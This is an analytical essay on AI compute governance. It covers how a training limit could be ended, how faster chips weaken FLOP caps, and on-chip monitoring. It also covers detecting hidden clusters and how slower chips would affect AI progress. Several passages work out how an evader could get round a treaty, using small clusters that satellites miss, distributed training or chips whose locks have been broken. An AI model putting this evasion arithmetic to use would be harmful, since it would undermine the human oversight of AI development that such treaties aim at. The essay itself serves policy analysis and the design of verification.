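Heninger's view that restrictions tend to last is based mostly on domestic regulation. In 1974, for example, American scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the pause with strict guidelines, some of which remain in force. A treaty between rival powers may be more fragile. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once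 it had done its job. They mainly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

Three of the eight treaties no longer apply, and all three capped the size or number of weapons, much as a training limit would cap FLOP. Japan gave notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Newer agreements replaced the nuclear treaty START, and the last of those has expired. The other five, which ban nuclear or biological weapons, try to stop their spread, or set environmental goals, are still in force, though two date only from 2015 and 2017. Eight cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they are closer to a training limit than domestic rules on laboratory work are.

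Finke would let a country withdraw from an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose four months because a country outside the agreement might build a frontier data centre that quickly. If the chips were already installed, four months might be long enough to prepare a very large training run but too short for other governments to agree on a response.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an AI Futures Project proposal to remove the overhang if an agreement fails. The parties would destroy the computing hardware built after the deal. Rivals could hold switches that disable each other's new data centres. They could also build the centres in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada, for example, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If the plan worked, hardware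 progress during the pause would add almost nothing to the jump when the limit ended. A great power would first have to accept that its rival could destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The case for moving early

Some people also cite the risk of an overhang as an argument against slowing down at all. In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that building advanced AI sooner could be safer. He reasoned that developers would already be using much of the available computing, so progress would have to wait for new hardware and society would have more time to adapt. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a pause would make a sudden leap in AI abilities more likely and limit safety researchers to studying weak models.

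Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI answer the argument for speed in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that using all the available computing power would keep progress gradual, because an AI that needed much of the world's hardware might discover better algorithms or chip designs. The same hardware could then run thousands of copies of it. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, which suggests that AI could become much more efficient.

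Training also creates an overhang, even if it happens early, because the developer can use the cluster for inference once the run ends. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and only about eight to run. On those numbers, the training cluster could have run more than a thousand copies at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that Altman later built far more computing hardware, which weakened his own argument. Across the industry, annual purchases of AI chips grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025, largely because better models created more demand. Moving quickly to reach advanced AI before chips became abundant has therefore helped pay for more chips.

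The two sides also disagree about safety research, and more chips would not settle that dispute. If researchers learn mostly from models close to the dangerous ones, a long pause followed by a jump gives them little time to study those models. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to make dangerous models safe, so reaching them sooner would only leave less time to find out. Stein-Perlman also worries about rushing through the last stages before very dangerous models, and he proposes changing how a limit ends.

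### Raising a limit in steps

Stein-Perlman suggests deciding in advance what will follow a limit, and perhaps raising the ceiling gradually instead of removing it. Finke develops this idea for an international agreement in which each increase would depend on a "relaxation condition", such as progress in safety research or approval by an expert council. A high enough ceiling would in effect end the agreement.

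The conditions for ending a limit are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers who expected the agreement to lapse could prepare for a larger run in the meantime. Conditions based on safety research would track the danger better, but governments might disagree about whether developers had met them. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties could not accept them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or terminate it. Terminating it then would release the largest overhang, up to 104x on the trends in the table, after governments had failed to agree on what was safe.

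The length of a staged exit depends on how fast the ceiling rises compared with developers' available computing. Suppose a three-year limit has left a 16-fold overhang, and available computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If governments let the ceiling grow fourfold a year, about the long-run growth rate of training compute, developers would use up the overhang in about six years. If it grew tenfold a year, they would need about two years, and if it grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would never use it up.

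The overhang would take less time to clear if hardware had improved more slowly during the limit. With no improvement in price-performance, the overhang would be about 5x, and the fourfold schedule would clear it in about three and a half years. In that case, governments could raise the ceiling at a familiar pace without keeping the rule in place for so long.

A limit can cap the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable, rather than setting a fixed number of FLOP. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing and then reduce that share. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing this way. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

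If a cap limits the share of a company's computing that can go to capability research, the permitted amount grows with the company's total computing. Lifting the cap could raise the share from 15% back to 64%, a jump of about 4.3x, whether the cap had lasted one year or ten. But the restriction weakens as the company adds chips. If its computing grew 2.5-fold a year, its capability research would return to its original size after about 19 months. Regulators who wanted to maintain the slowdown would have to keep lowering the share, and each reduction would enlarge the jump when the cap ended.

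## Faster chips and the enforcement of a training limit

Faster chips also weaken a training limit while it is in force. A forbidden run takes a fixed number of operations, and as chips improve, a developer can carry them out with less money, less electricity and less equipment to hide. But new chips can include circuits that report or restrict what they compute, which would make a limit easier to enforce. A freeze on chip design would stop both developments.

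### The 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculated that such a cluster, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach the outright limit of 10^24. The five-year figure given earlier assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, and 40% utilisation. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so two years is the better estimate of how quickly someone could break the limit.

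An evader would probably want to finish sooner. With 100 H100s, the run would take 117 days. The table shows what the same 117-day run would need with faster chips, assuming each costs as much as an H100 and draws the same 700 watts.

| Speed of each chip | Chips needed | Power draw of the chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100 | 70 kW | $3.1 million |
| 2 times as fast | 50 | 35 kW | $1.6 million |
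| 4 times as fast | 25 | 18 kW | $780,000 |
| 8 times as fast | 13 | 9 kW | $410,000 |

In practice, faster chips also cost more. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and 1.4 times as expensive, so the run would take 40 B200s, which would cost about $1.8 million. If Epoch AI's trends continue, the cost of a given amount of computing will fall to an eighth in a little over five years, and the electricity it uses will fall to an eighth in about seven and a half years.

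If the treaty allowed 16 chips of any kind outside monitored facilities, the limit would soon be too loose. Sixteen chips eight times as fast as an H100 would pass 10^22 FLOP within a day and 10^24 in three months. The draft sets the limit in H100-equivalents, so only two such chips could stay outside a monitored facility, and they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

An American export rule of November 2026 also sets its threshold in processing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence when a data centre would give companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is speed multiplied by bits per operation. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, or about 95 chips that are eight times as fast.

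As chips get faster, such a rule permits the same computing power in a smaller, cheaper cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and draw 11 kW. Under the table's assumptions, two chips with the same combined speed would cost about $60,000 and draw 1.4 kW, about as much as an electric heater. More people could afford such a cluster, and an evader could spread a run over several of them. Seven clusters of the permitted size could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half months if they worked together without losing speed.

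The draft forbids that, but the technical obstacles are shrinking. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. In one project, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Partly to make such distributed training harder, the draft also limits an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

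### Finding hidden clusters

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can get before inspectors can no longer tell it from an ordinary building. The last column of the table below adds the power the data centre would need if its chips were four times as efficient. Efficiency would take about five years to improve that much at the 32% annual gain reported earlier.

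| Computing power | Power with H100s | What an observer would see | Power with chips 4 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water chillers on a fairly small building | 2.5 MW |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 250 kW |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 25 kW |

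Satellites can find most sites above 10 MW. In one test, a program that classifies data centres found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. That is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are not much help in finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kW.

Better efficiency affects visibility most for limits in the middle of the proposed range. An evader needs 100 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, and a cluster of that size is already hard to spot. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 10,000 H100s and about 10 MW, enough for satellites to detect. After five more years of progress, the site would need 2.5 MW and might go undetected. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. At that limit, the power needed would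 fall from 100 MW to 25 MW, and the site would remain visible.

Faster chips could also make the initial search for existing clusters too slow. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. That schedule leaves evaders slightly too little time to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100s and 117 days on 100. Suppose governments signed the treaty when the standard chip was twice as fast as an H100, and 100 of these chips were as hard to find as 100 H100s are now. The chips could finish the run in 58 days, and inspectors might not find them until six weeks later.

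Once a limit is in force, faster chips help evaders only if some of them escape monitoring. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, hidden stocks can contain only chips made before the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because so few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. They add that stealing or diverting chips in transit is easier when an evader needs fewer of them.

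Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A smuggler who needed 13 chips would be much harder to catch than one who needed 100.

### Chips and algorithms compared

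Algorithmic progress would weaken a limit even if chips stopped improving. The next table compares how quickly each kind of progress cuts the cost of the chips needed to train a model of a given ability.

| What improves | Yearly fall in cost | Time to fall to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.5x | 11.4 years |
| Algorithms only, at 3x a year | 3x | 4.2 years |
| Chips and algorithms, at 3x a year | 4.5x | 3.1 years |
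| Algorithms only, at 10x a year | 10x | 2 years |

The 3x rate is the lowest in Barnett's range, so algorithmic progress erodes a training limit considerably faster than hardware progress does. Restrictions on research would have to slow algorithmic progress to about 1.5x a year before the two eroded the limit equally fast. Slower hardware progress would help a treaty that achieved this more than it would help a treaty that covered only training runs.

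Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the FLOP limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cluster size that inspectors need to watch falls to a third each year. After three years, about 0.6 of one H100 could do what takes 16 H100s today. That much computing power costs about $19,000 at 2025 prices. If chips keep improving, it would cost only about $5,600 and draw less than 200 watts. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

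### Monitoring built into chips

New chips could make a limit easier to enforce by helping inspectors check how owners use them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only with up-to-date software and, where governments required it, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically and could withhold renewal if the owner refused an inspection. The chip would then stop working when the licence expired.

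The H100 already has some of the necessary parts. It counts its own arithmetic operations, and it has a protected area that can prove which software is running. But Ansari notes that the counters are a debugging tool that owners can access through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. The protected area can't yet cover a job that runs on many chips at once, as every large training run does.

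Estimates of how long better monitoring would take vary with how determined a cheat it has to withstand:

| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Develop hardened on-chip monitoring | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| Develop monitoring that can resist a state cheating in secret | 2 to 5 years | Aarne and colleagues, as Scher and colleagues report |
| Spread it widely through new chips | about 4 more years | Aarne and colleagues, as Ansari reports |
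| Retrofit old chips, if inspectors already track them | 1 to 2 years | Scher and colleagues |

If monitoring spread only through new chips, the process would take five and a half to nine years. Retrofitting could shorten that to two and a half to seven years. Most of the work remains to be done. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip counting of training operations as needing research, with no working prototype.

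Location checks are much closer to deployment. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Researchers have demonstrated this on H100s, so governments could start without waiting for new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

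The Chip Security Act would require location checks on AI chips subject to American export controls. When Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, the bill gave companies six months to comply, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. It also required two government departments to study other security mechanisms. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, but has passed one every year for half a century.

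The Chip Security Act would not give governments a way to turn chips off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. Barnett wants new chips to work only while their location can be verified, which would need a stronger law.

#### How long old chips would stay in use

If the world's AI computing power kept growing tenfold every two years, chips sold after a monitoring rule took effect would provide about 68% of it after one year and 90% after two. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips remain, whatever their share. A hundred old H100s would be enough for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. To remove that risk, owners would have to retire, destroy or retrofit the old chips, or move them into monitored facilities.

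A freeze on chip design could delay this process. Designers could not add new security circuits, and owners would have less reason to replace chips that still worked. Governments could still use location checks and firmware updates, though owners might refuse the updates and a capable state could probably defeat them.

The delay in on-chip monitoring might not matter much for large data centres, because the draft treaty relies at first on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. Operators could also connect chips with slower cables, which would hinder training more than inference because training moves far more data between chips. These methods work with existing hardware, but they would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors to very sensitive sites. Reliable on-chip monitoring would reduce the need for those visits.

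### Better security at the same speed

Governments could allow new chips that improve security but are no faster or more efficient than existing ones. MIRI's draft is compatible with this, since it restricts the design of faster and more efficient AI chips but supports research on monitoring.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block would check separately for permission to operate, so an attacker would have to defeat many at once. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but thinks the design may need more space to resist physical attacks. Petrie's earlier design, an off-switch in firmware, would be faster to introduce but easier to defeat.

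A cap on arithmetic speed alone would not be enough, because designers could still improve memory and connections, as Nvidia did with the H20. The rule would also need to limit memory speed and energy use. Rival governments would have to trust that the chips contained no hidden back doors, which is hard to establish. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed ways to check that factories make chips as designed and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection.

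Few buyers would choose a chip that was no faster than their old one and that someone else could switch off, so governments would probably have to require replacement. About two-thirds of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so replacing all of it with chips of the same speed would take about 18 months of factory output at last year's rate. Total computing power would not grow during that time.

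Governments might instead allow faster chips that carried the new security features. If the locks worked, extra speed would not help an evader, because a hidden chip would lose its licence. Ansari thinks a state with specialised laboratories could break the locks on individual chips but not on thousands of them. This is less reassuring as chips get faster, because an evader needs fewer of them. With chips eight times as fast as an H100, a 117-day run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 13 unlocked chips, while a run of 10^27 FLOP over the same period would need about 12,500. A strict limit would therefore give governments a stronger reason to restrict chip speed as well.

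## What slower chips would do to the pace of AI progress

A government that restricted chip speed to make a training limit easier to enforce would also slow the research that the limit still allows. Developers find better methods mostly by running experiments, and faster chips let them run more experiments for the same money. How much this would delay AI progress depends on how well researchers could keep improving their models if their computing power grew more slowly.

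Computing power grows because chips get better and because companies buy more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. On the trends given earlier, better price-performance accounts for about 43% of the growth in computing power across the industry.

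### Slower chips, fewer chips or no growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a simple rule for how a slowdown in computing affects AI abilities in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by the time horizon, which the research group METR defines as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D computing also grew at a steady rate.

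In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the same kind of equation as chips did in the research model described earlier, with experiment compute in place of research spending. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow together, the whole thing reduces to one line:

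growth of time horizon = c × growth of R&D computing

Here c is a constant that they estimate from past data, and both growth rates are in doublings per year. If computing doubles half as often, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

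The table applies the rule to Epoch AI's industry trends. The last column is for an AI ability that would be four years away if those trends continued.

| What changes | Yearly growth in computing | Pace of AI progress | Time to reach the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5x | 100% | 4 years |
| Price-performance grows 22% a year instead of 49% | 2.1x | 78% | 5.1 years |
| Price-performance stops improving | 1.7x | 57% | 7 years |
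| Spending stays flat, chips keep improving | 1.5x | 43% | 9.3 years |
| Computing stops growing | 1x | falls towards zero | no date |

The rule probably overstates these long delays. It treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which implies that more or better researchers would make no difference. The evidence for the rule is also partial. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at every size. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly the pattern the rule requires, though it flattened a little for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the link between experiments and better algorithms, which matters more under a training limit.

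### Why the effect comes late

A lab does its research on all the chips it has, but better designs affect only the chips it has yet to buy. If price-performance stopped improving, spending on chips kept growing 1.7-fold a year and no chips wore out, developers would still get most of the computing in the first year that they would otherwise have had.

Slower chip progress would slow AI research less than it slows growth in computing power. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model, now called the AI Futures Model, that predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding. Its builders assume, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. The last column below uses that figure.

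| Years after new chips stop improving | Installed computing, compared with the trend | Research effort, compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 95% |
| 2 | 69% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 76% |

The losses of research effort are counted from when the slower designs reach the market. A cut in chip research in 2027 would first affect chips due in about 2029, so the 5% loss would appear around 2030 and the 24% loss around 2032.

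Labs could also soften a slowdown by moving chips between uses. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if total computing grew more slowly, developers could still scale up training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of it. A training limit would rule that out for the largest runs, but labs could give experiments a larger share instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) shows that they can do this quickly. In August, security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models. Within a week, the number of chips running one type of training experiment on models of that class fell 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

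Without a training limit, slower improvement in chips would matter more for large runs than it has in the past. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. It attributes about 40% of the recent growth to more chips and about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. But runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, growth in training compute would have to come from more chips or faster ones.

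### An estimate with the AI Futures Model

In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a member of the team behind the AI Futures Model used it to forecast what would happen if experiment and training compute stopped growing. The main milestone is the automated coder, which AI Futures Project defines as an AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The forecasts use the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

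| When computing stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

Stopping two years later shrinks the delay from nine years to one. Installed chips stay in use, so two more years of growth at 2.5x a year would leave developers with about six times as much computing power. By 2029 they would also have much less research left to do.

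The nine-year figure comes with a simplified calculation that shows where it comes from. Experiment compute now grows about threefold a year, and the team expects that to slow to twofold by 2030. At 2.5x the research effort for 10x the compute, this adds between 1.3x and 1.55x to research effort each year. Human labour grows about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5x. A hundredfold increase in coding labour roughly doubles research effort in the model, which the calculation rounds up to threefold to allow for other kinds of research work. Labour then adds 1.1x to 1.2x a year. With midpoints of 1.4x and 1.15x, the share that comes from experiment compute is:

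log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 70%

If compute stops growing, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate. Software progress slows gradually toward 30% of its old pace, because the experiments researchers can no longer add would have taken time to produce results. It averages about half its old pace over the first 12 years. Software supplies roughly half of AI progress, and growth in training compute, which supplies the other half, stops immediately. Overall progress therefore averages about a quarter of its old pace, so those 12 years bring about as much progress as three years did before.

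#### The same sum under a training limit

On these figures, a training limit that held the largest runs at their present size would leave AI progress at about half its current pace. The remaining progress would come from software, and slower chips could affect only that part. If all computing stopped growing as well, the pace would fall to a quarter of today's. If only chip design froze and companies kept buying more chips at the usual rate, experiment compute would lose 43% of its growth. Assuming 43% of the fall from a half to a quarter, progress would run at about 40% of today's pace.

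An AI ability that is four years away at today's pace would take about eight years under the limit on training alone, ten if chip design were also frozen, and sixteen with no growth in computing power. The two extra years from the freeze are an upper estimate because they assume chips stop improving on the first day.

#### What the estimate depends on

The most important input is the estimate that ten times the compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, which comes from researchers' judgement and not from an experiment. If the increase were only 1.5-fold, compute's share of the growth would fall from 70% to about 54%. If it were fivefold, the share would rise to about 82%.

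The simplified calculation also leaves out AI labour. If AI agents raised labour's yearly contribution from 1.15x to 1.4x, compute's share would fall to half. The full model includes automation, but in that model extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because experiments become the bottleneck.

Another setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. Changing this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Others in the discussion had different intuitions, and one guessed that ending all processor production would lengthen timelines by a factor of only 1.3 to 3.

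AI Futures Project has since moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Nobody is going to stop the growth of AI computing by the start of 2027, and if the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, a stop in 2029 would come too late to delay it. A 2029 stop could still lengthen the period between the automated coder and superintelligence, which it roughly tripled in the earlier run. Slower chips would therefore matter most after AI had taken over much of the research.

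### Progress without more chips

Researchers have long disagreed about whether chips would still matter at that stage. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a loop that needs no new hardware. AI that can do AI research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again. If the loop were strong enough, slower chips would hardly slow AI progress.

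The main objection is that researchers need to run experiments, however clever they are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the question as whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, as when a researcher designs one careful experiment instead of running ten rough ones. With complements, a shortage of either holds back the whole. Economists often use this formula:

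speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0, more labour can always make up for missing compute, though with diminishing returns. When ρ is below zero and compute is fixed, progress can never go faster than 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed. The table gives the speed for fixed compute and growing labour.

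| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | no ceiling |

Epoch AI used a ρ of −0.4 as an example, from a study of American manufacturing, and argued that a feedback loop based on software alone would soon stall. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues in response that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The difference between the two positions is small when AI has multiplied research labour tenfold, but large when it has done so a thousandfold.

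Under the formula with ρ at −0.4, doubling compute speeds up research by 38% today, but by 91% once labour has grown a thousandfold, because by then researchers will far outnumber the experiments they can run. With ρ at 0, the gain is 41% in both cases. If Epoch AI's figure is right, slower chips would hold back automated research much more than today's research.

#### How scarce are experiments?

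Forethought doubts the factory figures for several reasons. The figures come from settings in which the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. Better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.

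A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so developers can run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, and algorithms have kept improving. A strongly negative ρ has another problem. The formula treats compute and labour alike, so with labour fixed at today's level, even a huge increase in compute could speed up progress by at most 5.7x at ρ = −0.4. The compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, while research labour grew by three or four, so a strongly negative ρ would imply that most of that compute was nearly useless, which is hard to believe.

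Spending by AI labs is mixed evidence on whether computing and researchers are complements. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two were complements, labs would spend a growing share of their budgets on researchers, and they haven't. But the cost of a frontier-sized experiment has risen while wages have stayed roughly constant. If researchers and experiments of that size were complements, the share spent on computing would grow, and it has. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need frontier-sized experiments or can use smaller ones.

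Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that large runs matter because the methods mentioned earlier help more as runs get bigger. If future advances are like this, AI researchers could invent them on old chips but would need larger runs to get the benefit. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the efficiency gain from older language models to today's Transformers is more than 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two such changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. Improvements in data may not follow the same pattern.

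Ho leans towards strong bottlenecks and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at about 15%. Forethought defines a software explosion in almost the same way and puts the chance at 10% to 40%. The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself.

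#### More chips and faster chips

Faster chips may help automated research more than a larger number of old ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that many steps of an experiment have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or some other technical advance can shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their number grows.

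On this view, a freeze on chip design would slow the loop even if factories kept turning out old chips. It's unclear by how much, because a chip with better price-performance doesn't always finish a chain of steps sooner. The B200's second die, for example, doubles the arithmetic done in parallel, which won't necessarily shorten such a chain. Faster memory and links between chips may matter more than advertised speed. Trammell doesn't claim that these limits would prevent an explosion, and notes that researchers have barely studied how strong they are.

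### What automated research looks like so far

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) contains the best recent evidence on how far AI can replace research labour. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

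OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If ten times the compute yields 2.5 times the research effort, losing 30% of its compute reduces a team's effort by about 13%. The researchers therefore valued the agents as though they sped up research by roughly 15%. With the simplified calculation's figure for labour, the headcount answer implies a speedup of 13%. The two estimates are surprisingly close, but they rest on 101 employees' guesses about a three-month swap, and the agents have been improving quickly.

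A speed-up of 15% is small next to the growth in agent use. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents' running time rose from half a working day per researcher per day to 5.7 working days. Yet staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This suggests a modest acceleration at most, though the two figures cover different periods.

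Compute already limits some of this work. OpenAI calls it "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The company ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its stock of chips had also grown a lot, so the figures can't separate the effect of agents from that of hardware. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, February 2026) reported that researchers outside the language-model teams were often refused computing power or given too little to validate their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that foundational research still got the majority of the company's compute.

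The history of OpenAI's models supports both sides. The company recently published scores for how well its models predict text, a measure of pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models, so better methods greatly improved its AI without better pre-training. But the company's spending on research computing nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone, so it did not develop those methods on a fixed stock of chips.

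Pre-training has since improved sharply. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, most of the gains would arrive before a cut in chip research affected the chips that labs use.

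### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that faster hardware is probably bad for the world, for reasons beyond its effect on when powerful AI arrives. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 reading-group guide to the chapter, lists these reasons. More hardware lets people build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding. It also means more spare computing power when the breakthrough comes, which makes the transition faster and leaves less time to respond. Finally, it lets small projects compete, and Bostrom expected those to care less about safety.

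Slower hardware would give people more time to prepare and would push developers towards methods they understood. The second benefit now looks less certain than the first. Pachocki says modern AI comes mostly from training a very large predictor on vast amounts of data, a single simple process that is hard to interpret. He says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. This is close to the brute force Bostrom feared. With scarcer compute, developers would look for more efficient algorithms, but those need not be easier to understand.

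Slower chips would keep small projects out for longer, but better algorithms cut training costs faster than better chips do and would eventually let them in.

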